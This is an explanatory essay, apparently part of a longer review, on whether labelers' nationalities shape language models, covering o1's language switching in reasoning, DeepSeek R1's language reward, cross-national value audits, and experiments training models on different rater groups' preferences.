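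The goblins also show how easily an outsider could misjudge where a model's vocabulary came from. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4, because OpenAI began training GPT-5.5 before finding the cause. Someone with access only to GPT-5.5's answers would have no reason to suspect a personality setting from an earlier model. OpenAI could trace the habit because it had the reward scores, the training samples and the SFT data.

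## Why reasoning models switch languages in their chain of thought

The dispute about labelers' traces in reasoning models is over Chinese characters rather than the word "delve". Gizmodo's *Why Does ChatGPT’s Algorithm ‘Think’ in Chinese?* reports that on January 5, 2025, an X user asked why OpenAI's o1 was "thinking in chinese". Four days later, another user, Rishab Jain, posted a similar case from a conversation of at least five messages, none of them in Chinese. Other people saw o1 start reasoning in English, switch to Chinese, Persian or another language, and then answer in English. TechSpot reports that this happened even on simple counting tasks.

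Ted Xiao, a Google DeepMind researcher, offered an explanation the same day as Jain's post. Xiao wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic buy PhD-level reasoning data in science, mathematics and coding from outside labeling services, and that "many of these data providers are based in China" because of cost and the supply of experts. If so, the Chinese in o1's reasoning would come from the people who wrote its training examples.

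Other experts objected that o1 was just as likely to switch to Hindi or Thai, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's AI Reasoning Model 'Thinks' In Chinese Sometimes*. The report gives no counts, so "just as likely" may be only an impression. Users also tend to post what surprises them, and a line of Chinese or Thai stands out in a screenshot more than a line of Spanish.

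### What OpenAI has disclosed

These users saw only summaries of o1's chain of thought. OpenAI explains in its system card that a separate model writes the summaries shown in ChatGPT. The Chinese text may have come from o1's reasoning, or the summarizer may have introduced it. OpenAI describes testing the summaries for harmful content and copied training text, but neither test would catch an unwanted change of language.

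OpenAI says it trained o1 on public material, partners' private data and datasets developed in-house. The public material included open-source datasets and "reasoning data". OpenAI does not name any labeling vendor or country. When Gizmodo asked about the Chinese text, the company did not immediately explain it.

OpenAI was no more open about o3, a later model in the same series. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) records that OpenAI submitted its own answers on o3 to the Foundation Model Transparency Index. In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, the entries for the sources of new human-made data, the workers' locations and the languages of the training text all read "Not disclosed". The page mentions a vendor with workers in Kenya, but only in a sample answer that the index provides to guide companies, which could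 easily be mistaken for a disclosure by OpenAI.

None of this confirms or contradicts Xiao's claim. The published parts of Xiao's post name no vendor, contract or dataset. Xiao worked for a competitor of OpenAI, and may have known how the industry buys data without knowing what went into o1. Mercor's figures on its mostly American workforce cover 2025, after OpenAI released o1, so they aren't evidence either way. Luca Soldaini of the Allen Institute for AI told TechCrunch that such observations are "impossible to back up due to how opaque these models are".

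### What each explanation predicts

Xiao's explanation depends on the unstated assumption that experts hired in China write training data in Chinese. An American client would more likely want English, the language InstructGPT's labelers mostly worked in. A Chinese physicist's English solutions might leave some unusual phrasing in a model, but they would not teach it to write Chinese characters.

Even if some of the solutions were in Chinese, they would explain only the switches to Chinese. Explaining Hindi would require a second group of labelers, perhaps in India, and explaining Thai would require a third. Persian is even harder to explain this way, because American sanctions make Iran an unlikely supplier. Whatever made o1 switch to Persian and Thai could presumably have made it switch to Chinese as well, which weakens the argument that labelers caused the Chinese and something else caused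 the rest.

Clément Delangue, the chief executive of the AI company Hugging Face, suggested a different source for the Chinese text. TechCrunch grouped him with people who pointed to Chinese characters in the training data, but in the post that TechSpot reproduces, he asked whether companies with closed models were using open datasets or other open-source AI, a field that Chinese developers dominated. In that case the Chinese would come from published data, perhaps including text by other models, and would not be evidence of whom OpenAI hired.

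Three other explanations for language switching don't involve labelers or Chinese developers. The model's general training text may have included a lot of Chinese. The model may use whichever language expresses an idea in the fewest tokens. Or reinforcement learning may have rewarded correct answers regardless of the language of the reasoning.

| Explanation | Languages to expect | When switching should appear | What should reduce it |
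|---|---|---|---|
| Experts in China wrote the reasoning examples | Chinese | After SFT | Removing or translating their examples |
| General training text | The commonest languages in that text | Already in the base model | A different mix of text |
| Saving tokens | Whichever is shortest for the idea | During reinforcement learning, if it rewards brevity | A tokenizer that treats languages more equally |
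| Reward for correct answers only | Any language the base model knows | During reinforcement learning, increasingly | A reward for staying in one language |

Token savings can explain some single-word switches. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that used the English word "undefined" in a Chinese sentence about dividing by zero. The English word takes one token, while either Chinese equivalent takes two. But Thai and Hindi usually take more tokens than English, so token savings don't explain switches from English to those languages. Training also wouldn't push a model to save tokens unless it rewarded brevity, and DeepSeek's R1-Zero wrote longer and longer responses as its training went on.

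The general-text and reward explanations work best together. The model learns many languages from general text, and a reward based only on correct answers does not penalize using any of them. This could account for occasional Persian, Hindi and Thai even without labelers in countries where those languages are spoken. It also fits the mixture of languages in Mistral's early experiments.

### Mixed languages in DeepSeek's R1

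DeepSeek published far more than OpenAI about how it trained its reasoning model, including how it handled mixed languages. R1-Zero was trained without worked solutions from labelers, but it still sometimes combined English and Chinese in a single chain of thought. *DeepSeek-R1* tentatively attributes this to the base model's training data, mostly in those two languages. A model can evidently mix languages without examples from labelers, whatever happened at OpenAI.

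The details of the training help explain why. R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each question, and DeepSeek compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes every token in the right attempts more likely, including any Chinese words that had nothing to do with the success, and every token in the wrong attempts less likely. These effects on language switching should roughly cancel out over many questions if switches are equally common in right and wrong attempts, but switching will spread if attempts with switches succeed more often.

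R1-Zero's training did little to keep the model close to its original behavior. DeepSeek set the penalty for moving away from a reference model at only 0.001, and replaced that reference with the latest version of R1-Zero every 400 steps of a 10,400-step run.

DeepSeek then tried to keep R1 to one language, mainly because mixed reasoning is unpleasant to read. To build the first set of examples, it gave R1-Zero thousands of questions, kept readable attempts with correct answers, and filtered out those that mixed languages. It also instructed another model, DeepSeek-V3, to "Translate the thinking process to the same language as the question." The labelers who restyled and checked the reasoning were following this one-language policy, and presumably would have done so whatever language they spoke at home.

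DeepSeek added a reward for consistency during reinforcement learning:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

This reward is added to the reward for a correct answer. A chain of thought with 5% of its words in the wrong language loses 0.05, whereas a correct answer adds 1. Switching languages would therefore still increase the expected total reward if those words raised the chance of a correct answer by more than five percentage points.

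To test how the consistency reward affected performance, DeepSeek trained a small model with and without it. The model had 7 billion parameters, about a hundredth as many as R1, and had learned from the same initial examples. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more in its reasoning as training went on. With the reward, its language stayed stable, its math performance was about the same, and its coding performance fell slightly. The experiment is small, but it counts against the simple explanation that the mixing comes from labelers, because mixing grew during reinforcement learning even though DeepSeek had removed it from the examples.

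Judgments of helpfulness had little chance to affect the language of R1's reasoning, because the helpfulness reward model evaluated only the final part of each response, after the chain of thought. The safety reward model evaluated the reasoning as well. DeepSeek trained it on responses to 106,000 prompts, labeled safe or unsafe according to the company's guidelines. If people's judgments influenced R1's chain of thought at this stage, they more likely affected what it said about dangerous subjects than which language it used.

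R1 may also reason and even answer in English when asked a question in a language other than Chinese or English. This would be odd if a model simply took on its developer's home language. DeepSeek again suggests that the base model's training text may be the cause.

### Experiments on language mixing

Li and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania looked for the training stage at which language mixing appears. They gave 500 mathematics problems, in both Chinese and English, to models from Alibaba and DeepSeek and counted language switches outside formulas. Mixing was common only when the question was in Chinese.

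| Model | Training so far | Answers to Chinese questions with a switch | Switches per problem | Tokens not in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | General text | 14.8% | 1.98 | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT and preference training | 8.8% | 0.36 | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Reinforcement learning on checkable problems | 77.4% | 7.22 | 4.28% |
| QwQ-32B | The same, later release | 29.2% | 6.20 | 0.48% |
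| DeepSeek-V3 | SFT and preference training | 8.4% | 0.39 | 0.08% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Several stages, with the language reward | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.38% |

In Alibaba's models, language mixing fell after SFT and preference training, the stages where labelers have the most influence, and rose sharply after reinforcement learning. If labelers' examples had introduced the mixing, one would expect the opposite. But QwQ also differs from the earlier models in its SFT data, so the comparison isn't controlled, and Li and colleagues call their conclusion about reinforcement learning preliminary. They found better evidence in versions of another small model saved at successive points in a single reinforcement learning run. Mixing increased during the run, and within each group of attempts, those with mixed languages did better than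 those without.

R1-Zero seems to contradict the pattern, since it switched in fewer answers than R1. Li and colleagues suspect this is due to their sampling method, which always took the most probable next token. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that this method gives unstable results with long reasoning. The last two columns suggest another reason. R1-Zero switched about a twentieth as often as R1 but had more than twice the share of its text in the other language, so its switches must have lasted much longer. DeepSeek's language reward could explain the difference, because it counts words, not switches. R1's stray English words would have reduced that reward by less than half a percent.

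When the questions were in English, QwQ-32B-Preview used Chinese in 0.6% of its answers, or three problems out of 500. No other model in the table did so more often. These models come from two Chinese companies, yet they drift toward English and hardly ever toward Chinese. Too little is known about either company's labelers to test whether their nationality matters, especially since Chinese developers also hire in Kenya. But the results suggest that the language of a developer's home country is a poor predictor of the language its models will drift into.

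OpenAI's o1 may not have switched from English to Chinese often. Nobody outside OpenAI knows its rate, and even at 0.6%, a million conversations in English would produce about 6,000 with some Chinese, more than enough for a few widely shared screenshots. If o1 did switch often, the rarity of such switches in Chinese models could support Xiao, since it would mean that something unusual may have happened at OpenAI.

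The kinds of language switch that Li and colleagues found in QwQ-32B-Preview also suggest different causes. The most common was a short phrase, and another was an English technical term such as "polynomial long division". Both are easy to explain because such terms often appear in English in general training text. Sometimes the model changed language entirely when it got stuck, and it often still failed to solve the problem. Xiao had noticed Chinese in the middle of hard reasoning, which fits this last pattern and doesn't require Chinese labelers to explain it.

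Stock phrases are the best candidates for traces of training examples. QwQ-32B-Preview would interrupt Chinese reasoning with "wait a minute" or end it with the English heading "Final Answer". Li and colleagues suggest that these phrases may come from SFT data. Even if they do, a labeler, a developer using a template or another model could have written those examples.

### Whether the language changes the answer

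To test whether switching improves accuracy, Li and colleagues blocked QwQ-32B-Preview from writing English words, so that it had to reason about Chinese questions in Chinese. It then solved 28 fewer of the 500 problems, a drop of 5.6 percentage points that is unlikely to be chance. But blocking English improved its accuracy on fill-in questions from China's college entrance examination, probably because its training data contained such questions mostly in Chinese.

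Li and colleagues acknowledge that blocking words may itself hurt a model's performance. A model that usually writes "Cauchy-Schwarz inequality" in English has to find another wording when the English is suddenly blocked. Training avoids this disruption, which may be why DeepSeek's small model lost nothing in mathematics when it was trained to keep to one language. Li and colleagues cite DeepSeek's experiment as a sign that mixing languages helps, but the loss was slight and confined to coding. They also mention that Xie and colleagues (2025) came to the opposite conclusion, though on a single set of logic puzzles.

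Li and colleagues ran a more precise experiment on individual switches. They generated complete answers with and without a switch at a given point, and called the switch beneficial if only the answer with it was correct. They then trained a small network to predict from the model's internal activity which switches would help, and used it to block or force switches as the model wrote. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points on the 500 problems and by 2.9 on the examination questions, with wide variation between test runs. Some switches therefore help, but the model's own switching is not optimal.

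All of these experiments used mathematics, where the right answer is the same in every language. Moral and political answers may depend more on the language used. Tiezhen Wang, an engineer at Hugging Face, described preferring Chinese for arithmetic but switching to English to think about unconscious bias, having first learned about it in English. Keysar, Hayakawa and An (2012), whom Li and colleagues cite, reported that thinking in a foreign language reduces biases in people's decisions.

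A model could show a similar effect for a simpler reason. If Chinese and English texts about a political dispute tend to take different sides, reasoning in Chinese may make the positions common in Chinese texts more likely. One could test this by asking one model the same political questions, forcing it to reason in each language in turn, and comparing the stances of its answers. The labelers would be the same both times, so they could not explain any difference on their own. A researcher who compares two companies' models on such questions should check which language each one reasoned in before attributing differences in their answers to the people who trained them.

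### How much a switch reveals about a workforce

Chinese in o1's reasoning is only weak evidence that OpenAI bought data from China, because o1 could easily have produced it anyway. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 30% chance that OpenAI bought such data, and that reports of o1 switching to Chinese were 90% likely if OpenAI bought the data and 70% likely if it didn't. The reports should then raise the estimate to about 36%. These numbers are invented, but any realistic ones would have to account for R1-Zero, which mixed in Chinese without labelers' examples.

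The absence of switching reveals even less, because a developer can suppress it with a small reward, as Mistral and DeepSeek did, or translate the examples before training. The share of answers with a switch fell from 77.4% to 29.2% between two releases of Alibaba's QwQ, and Li and colleagues suspect that Alibaba added a language constraint. If Alibaba had also changed labeling vendors between those releases, an outsider who knew of the change might have attributed the drop to the new labelers.

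A pattern that the other explanations don't predict would be better evidence for Xiao's claim. For example, o1 might switch to Chinese often in subjects where OpenAI had bought expert solutions but rarely in equally difficult subjects where it hadn't. Only OpenAI knows which subjects those are. It could also search its SFT data for Chinese reasoning and check whether o1 was already switching before reinforcement learning began.

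## Do released models hold the values of the countries where labelers live?

People outside OpenAI cannot search its training data, but they can ask its released models survey questions about divorce, religion or duty to parents and compare the answers with public opinion in Kenya or the Philippines. If labelers pass on their values, the models' answers should resemble those of the populations the labelers come from.

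### How an audit works

An auditor puts a survey question to a model many times and records how often the model picks each option. The auditor then measures how far this distribution lies from each country's, averages the distances over many questions, and ranks the countries from nearest to farthest. For options with a natural order, da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, use this distance:

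distance(P, Q) = (|P₁ − Q₁| + |P₂ − Q₂| + … + |Pₖ₋₁ − Qₖ₋₁|) / (k − 1)

Here k is the number of options. P₁ is the share of one group choosing the first option, P₂ is the share choosing either of the first two, and so on. Q₁, Q₂ and so on are the same shares for the other group. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 if everyone in one group picks the first option and everyone in the other picks the last.

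Suppose the question is how important religion is in a person's life. In country A, 80% answer "very", 15% "rather", 4% "not very" and 1% "not at all". In country B, the shares are 20%, 20%, 30% and 30%. These figures and the model's answers below are invented.

| How the model answers | Very / rather / not very / not at all | Distance from A | Distance from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| In English | 0 / 20 / 60 / 20% | 0.58 | 0.17 |
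| In English, with the options reversed | 10 / 70 / 20 / 0% | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| In Hindi | 40 / 50 / 10 / 0% | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| At random | 25 / 25 / 25 / 25% | 0.41 | 0.07 |

The nearest country changes from B to A even though the model stays the same. Random answers come closest of all to country B because people there are divided, so a small distance doesn't prove that a model holds anyone's values.

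The model may also reply that an AI has no religion, and the auditor then has to drop the question or insist on an answer. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) had this problem in *Made-in China, Thinking in America* with questions such as whether abortion is justifiable. Five of their 20 models refused some questions in all 20 attempts, but three of the five answered once the prompt gave them a Chinese or American nationality.

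Real models' answers also change with how a question is asked, like the invented model's. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put 180 survey questions to five models, reversing the options or asking for a number instead of words. These changes often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries. In a separate test, the models rated job applicants' cover letters written to express different cultural values. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the models' preferences on three of six cultural dimensions. A reasoning model's apparent values may therefore depend on whether the auditor lets it reason.

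### From early chatbots to reasoning models

The first large audits date from 2023. Santurkar and colleagues compared models with American opinion. According to Khan and colleagues, that study found that two early OpenAI models gave conservative answers about religion, though their answers were usually liberal. Durmus and colleagues (2023) made comparisons between countries easier by combining questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center into one dataset.

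In 2024, researchers compared models before and after preference training. Every method they tested moved the answers toward American opinion relative to opinion in China, Jordan and Nigeria. QOSHE's *The 3 AI Problem* (2025) describes another 2024 paper, in which GPT's answers resembled those of English-speaking Protestant societies and differed from common opinion in the Philippines and Nigeria.

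*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison with new human data. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people, with representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants saw everyday chatbot requests, such as for writing help or travel recommendations, and chose among answers that expressed different values. In the paper's hypothetical example, a user struggling with a loss might prefer either religious or secular comfort. The researchers then had 21 models answer the same requests freely, and GPT-4o judged which values each answer expressed.

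The comparison used two scales derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religious belief, to secular ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress personal freedom. In English, all 21 models fell almost entirely in the secular and self-expressive quarter. Only 41% of people had preferences in the range the models covered. People varied widely within every country, including the United States, so the models didn't represent Americans as a whole either.

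*Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used a different method and found a partly similar pattern. In the study, 681 people rated how closely answers to real requests matched their own thoughts, and filled in a standard questionnaire on their values. The researchers could then link each answer to the values of the people it appealed to. When 44 models rated the same answers, they scored high on benevolence, security and self-direction and low on tradition.

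More recent models may be less alike. Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026) quotes an investigation in which The Economist asked 25 frontier models questions from the World Values Survey. The investor Tunguz was surprised by how much the models differed. DeepSeek R1 was very close to OpenAI's GPT-4o, while DeepSeek's later V4 Flash was at the opposite end of the traditional–secular scale from R1. The spread could be greater because the models are newer, but direct questions about values may also bring out differences that would not appear when the models help with a letter or a holiday.

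### What the labeling workforce would predict

The best-documented sources of cheap labeling include Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, India, Bangladesh and Pakistan. People in these countries are generally more religious than Western Europeans and place more weight on family duty. If labelers passed on their countries' average views, models should lean traditional, especially on religion and family.

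The audits mostly found that released models do not hold the values of the countries where labelers live. The models in Zhang and colleagues' study leaned secular, and GPT was far from Filipino and Nigerian opinion. The shift toward American opinion during preference training is especially hard to reconcile with the hypothesis, because labelers' choices should have moved the models toward opinion in the labelers' own countries at that stage.

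Some of the 21 models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi. The Hindi text they learned from is a simpler explanation than the influence of Indian labelers, because each model had the same labelers whichever language the researchers used. Hindi-speaking labelers could still have contributed if a developer hired them specifically for Hindi.

The results don't rule out a weaker form of the hypothesis. Labelers who pass an English test and a vendor's screening may be younger and less religious than their compatriots, and guidelines may require them to set their own beliefs aside. They can also choose only among the answers they see. Zhang and colleagues had models generate four answers to each request, as developers commonly do when they collect preferences. On average, 15% of these sets included a traditional answer, and 30% included one expressing survival values. A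 devout labeler in Nairobi would therefore usually have had no traditional answer to pick. When the researchers asked a model for four answers with diverse values, the shares rose to 60% and 53%.

An American workforce, by contrast, fits the audit results quite well. Mercor's contractors in 2025 were mostly in the United States, and well-educated American professionals might well favor secular answers. But a model trained mainly on English-language web pages would probably favor secular answers even without those contractors.

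### How much models value lives in different countries

One finding appears to support the idea that labelers in poorer countries influence models' values. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reported that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Arctotherium, a blogger who covers this research, lists the model's full order from most to least valued as Nigeria, Pakistan, India, Brazil, China, Japan, Italy, France, Germany, Britain and the United States. The top three countries all have many labelers, and Remotasks operated in Nigeria and Pakistan until two months before OpenAI released GPT-4o.

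Mazeika and colleagues did not ask GPT-4o how many Americans a Japanese person is worth. They described two outcomes, asked which "implied state of the world" it preferred, and required it to answer only "A" or "B". They put each pair in both orders and fitted a model in which every outcome has an average utility μ and a spread σ:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ converts the gap into a probability, and a gap of zero gives 50%. For each country, they then fitted a curve for the utility of saving N people:

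U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

An exchange rate is the number of people from one country whose rescue has the same utility as rescuing one person from another. If the curves for two countries have the same slope a, the rate is exp((gap in b) / a), so a small preference can produce a very large rate when the model is not very sensitive to numbers. If GPT-4o picked a Japanese life over an American one 59% of the time, the gap would be 0.23 when the combined spread is 1. One Japanese life would then be worth 1.26 American lives if a were 1, and ten if a were 0.1. The headline figure may therefore reflect how the model handles quantities as much as how it regards Americans.

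Khan and colleagues tested whether the preference depends on forcing a choice. When they gave GPT-4o a four-point scale with no neutral option, it again favored some countries over others. When they added a neutral midpoint, it chose "no preference" in every comparison of the 11 countries. These results are compatible with a weak bias that appears only when the model has to break a tie, but are hard to reconcile with a willingness to sacrifice ten Americans for one Japanese person.

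The result also depends on how the question is worded. In an independent rerun of the released code, GPT-4o's answers implied an exchange rate of 6.2 American lives per Japanese life. When each option also stated that the other group would die, the rate fell to 1.7. *Utility Engineering*'s first author replied that the original question was intentionally about comparing two pieces of news, not choosing whom to save, and that letting models reason first brought the rates much closer to one to one. The second point suggests the finding may be much weaker in reasoning models.

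In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) let five models write out some reasoning first and varied the task, such as writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. For a typical pair of outcomes, the rate at which the models traded one for the other changed by a factor of 2.47 between tasks. The broad ranking was stable, with saving lives above receiving money, but the ranking within the category of human lives was among the least stable.

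The *AI Values Dashboard*, a newer set of tests from the Center for AI Safety, the organization behind Mazeika's tests, covers models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Its questions about countries cover whose growing influence a model would welcome and which country it trusts more, and it switches off the models' reasoning. Its rankings therefore can't show whether current reasoning models still value lives unequally.

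Even if the original order is real, labelers are a doubtful explanation for it. Mazeika and colleagues measured preferences but did not test whether labelers caused them. They also did not test their own conjecture that overlapping pretraining data makes large models' values converge. The United States came last in the order, although Americans were among the largest groups in OpenAI's only published survey of its labelers. If Nigerian labelers raised the value models place on Nigerian lives, it is unclear why American labelers didn't do the same for American lives.

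The order also closely follows national income, from poorest to richest. A model could have learned this pattern from texts about global poverty or from training meant to prevent prejudice against disadvantaged groups, though these explanations are also guesses. A better test would include poor countries with hardly any labelers, such as Chad. Chad should rank well below Nigeria if labelers caused the pattern, but close to it if poverty did.

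### Does the developer's country matter?

Haslett and colleagues compared ten Chinese and ten American models with thousands of people in both countries, using a questionnaire about moral values and 19 World Values Survey questions about whether actions such as divorce are justifiable. All the models they could score answered more like the American participants than the Chinese ones, even though Chinese regulations require models to embody socialist values.

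On the World Values Survey questions, the models' answers were more similar to Americans' answers than to Chinese people's, by an average of 0.30 on a similarity scale from −1 to 1. A model's country of origin changed that gap by only about 0.03. Asking in Chinese or assigning a Chinese identity also had small effects. The moral questionnaire is less informative, because the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's.

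A model's country of origin also did not predict which countries it favored. Trhlik and colleagues asked models questions such as which of two countries had better "vibes" or cooler people. Models from France, China and the United States all leaned toward countries in the Global South. All five models in the study leaned further toward the Global South when writing a video script, and shifted toward richer countries when given no task.

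A developer's own decisions may matter more than its location. Tunguz describes xAI's Grok as "a traditional independent", distinct from the other models, which is consistent with xAI's instructions to its labelers to watch for "woke ideology". He attributes the differences between DeepSeek's two models to post-training, and the similarity between R1 and GPT-4o to shared training data and "similar labelers". Neither OpenAI nor DeepSeek has published enough about its labelers to check whether they were similar. DeepSeek also trained on web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models, which could have made R1 resemble GPT-4o even if the companies had no labelers in common.

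### Values that come from the base model

General training text is the most obvious source of a lean that American and Chinese models share. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (2026) found that early models changed the values in texts along predictable cultural lines. These models had not been extensively fine-tuned, so labelers probably did not cause much of the change.

The base model can also affect values through the reward model, because developers usually build reward models by further training an existing language model on comparisons. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each one score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained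 a reward model on each base with the same preference data. The one built on Llama gave its highest scores to versions of "Freedom", while the one built on Gemma scored "Love" highest.

The difference went beyond those two words. Across 54 versions of the question, Llama-based reward models relatively favored words about individual achievement, while Gemma-based ones favored words about relationships. The original Llama and Gemma models showed the same contrast before any instruction training, when labelers had had little chance to influence them.

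Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on the two base models, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to largely remove the gap, and even then both models still differed from one built on Alibaba's Qwen. The experiments used small models, one-word answers and a method that adjusts only a limited part of the network, so full-scale training might remove more of the gap. They still show that the same labelers' judgments can produce reward models with different values.

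However, a reward model's bias doesn't always transfer to the language model trained with it. In the 2024 comparison of models before and after preference training, one reward model rated 99.4% of other countries more negatively than the United States, but the resulting language model did not appear to have the same bias.

### Why an audit cannot identify the cause

An audit measures how close a finished model's opinions are to a country's, but not how far labelers moved them. Suppose a model is 0.2 from American opinion and 0.5 from Kenyan opinion. Web text alone could have put it there. Or web text could have left it 0.6 from Kenyan opinion, and Kenyan labelers could have moved it 0.1 closer. The audit results would be the same, although labelers left a trace only in the second case. Models' distance from Kenyan opinion is therefore evidence against a large Kenyan influence, but not against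 a modest one.

A match between a model's answers and a country's would also be ambiguous evidence of labelers' influence, especially if only the averages matched. Da Silva and colleagues asked models, including some that reason before answering, to respond as people of a given country, age, sex and education. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models typically scored 0.83 for matching each group's answers, but only 0.06 for reproducing which groups resembled one another. A model could therefore come close to the Indian average on religion without reproducing how Indians' views vary with age or education, and a few labelers in Bangalore would be only one of many possible reasons for the match.

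Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, asked three models for advice on dilemmas such as arranged marriage and duty to parents, on behalf of users from ten countries. Questions about family life might reveal more about a model's values than a rating scale does, but they would not show what caused those values.

Comparing a model before and after post-training accounts for the base model's starting point, but it doesn't separate the labelers' influence from that of the guidelines, synthetic answers and the developer's choice of algorithm. Christian and colleagues isolated the effect of the base model by keeping the labels fixed and changing only the base. To isolate the effect of the labelers, a researcher has to keep the base model, questions and instructions the same and change only the labelers.

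## Experiments that change whose opinions a model learns from

Few researchers have trained the same model on the judgments of different people. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) came closest in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot answers, then trained seven small open models on ratings from contrasting groups, such as men and women.

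### Training on different groups' ratings

Each person rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. All the questions concerned gender. The answers gave raters plenty to disagree about because they came from a model without safety training, which was sometimes told to respond as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person.

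Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. Conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants.

Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train a separate version of each model on each group's ratings, with equal numbers of ratings in each comparison. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the new versions' answers from 0 to 1 and marked emotional awareness as present or absent.

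| Ratings used in training | Quality measured | Difference, averaged over seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals' instead of conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White raters' instead of Black raters' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Women's instead of men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |

All three differences are statistically significant. The first means that about five more answers in a hundred counted as emotionally aware. These results are good evidence that changing who rates the answers can change a model even if the questions and training method stay the same.

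The direction of the differences is less intuitive, because training on the stricter raters' scores produced the better-behaved model in each case. Black and conservative raters saw more emotional awareness in the same answers, but the models trained on their ratings showed less of it. Men saw less toxicity, and the models trained on their ratings were more toxic.

Ali and colleagues don't offer a mechanism, but a simple one could explain their result. Suppose ten answers range in warmth from 1 to 10. Strict raters accept only those at 8 or above, while lenient raters accept those at 5 or above. Training on the strict raters' data then discourages answers at 5, 6 and 7, while training on the lenient raters' data encourages them. Someone who saw only the finished models might conclude that the lenient raters cared less about warmth, when they had just recognized it more readily.

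The choice of judge could also explain the result. If GPT-4o-mini rates emotional awareness more as White liberals do, it will give higher scores to models trained on their ratings. Two experts checked 50 of the scores and agreed with 85% of the judgments, but Black and conservative raters might have ranked the finished models differently.

Ali and colleagues also report no spillover between toxicity and emotional awareness. Models trained on women's toxicity ratings were no more emotionally aware than those trained on men's, and the political and racial contrasts made no significant difference to toxicity. However, the experiment may have been too small to detect spillover. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.243 and raised emotional awareness by 0.068. If the two changed in the same proportion, the 0.035 difference in toxicity between the women's and men's models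 would correspond to a difference of only about 0.01 in emotional awareness.

The seven models had 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, and all were "uncensored" versions with little or no safety training left. Two did no better than guessing on a four-option test of general knowledge. Only one, a modified Llama with 3 billion parameters, was labeled a reasoning model. The paper pools the results of all seven and measures nothing in the chain of thought, so it offers hardly any evidence about how raters affect a model's reasoning.

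### The treatment of the ratings

A developer also has to decide how to collect and combine ratings. Ali and colleagues tested several of these choices and concluded that they had stronger effects than the raters' demographics. That conclusion depends partly on units, because they report the effects of technical choices as relative percentages (53% for keeping all ratings instead of taking a majority vote) and those of demographics in percentage points. In the same data, the difference is smaller when all the effects are expressed on the toxicity scale.

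| Choice | Difference in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Women's or men's ratings | 0.035 |
| Five-point or yes-or-no ratings | 0.044 |
| All ratings or a majority vote | 0.084 |
| DPO or GRPO | 0.139 |

GRPO is the reinforcement learning method DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. The comparison between GRPO and DPO used toxicity and emotional awareness ratings together, so it isn't fully comparable with the others. The rating scale mattered about as much as the raters' gender, but the method of combining ratings mattered more than twice as much.

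Keeping every rating gives the model more examples than a majority vote does, which could explain some of its advantage. But averaging, like voting, leaves only one rating per answer, and it worked nearly as well as keeping them all. Averaging probably helps because a strong objection still affects the result. If two people consider an answer harmless and a third finds it extremely toxic, the average shifts toward the third person's rating, which a majority vote would discard.

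These choices complicate comparisons of released models. A developer could change its model more by abandoning majority voting than by replacing all its male raters with women, and outsiders would rarely know about either change.

### Reversing every preference

Bhatia and colleagues simulated two workforces that disagreed about every political question. They had an Alibaba model write a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts on topics such as immigration. They labeled every supportive answer as preferred in one dataset and every opposing answer as preferred in the other, so the datasets differed only in these labels.

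The effect of this reversal depended on the training method. On immigration, DPO raised a small Llama model's average probability of a supportive stance by 0.53 when the data favored support. When the data favored opposition, DPO moved the model only partway toward opposition, because the model initially gave opposing answers little probability. SimPO, a related method that does not compare the model with its starting version, raised support by 0.15. PPO, which penalizes moving away from the starting model, changed support by 0.00 with one dataset and −0.02 with the other, though weakening the penalty allowed larger changes.

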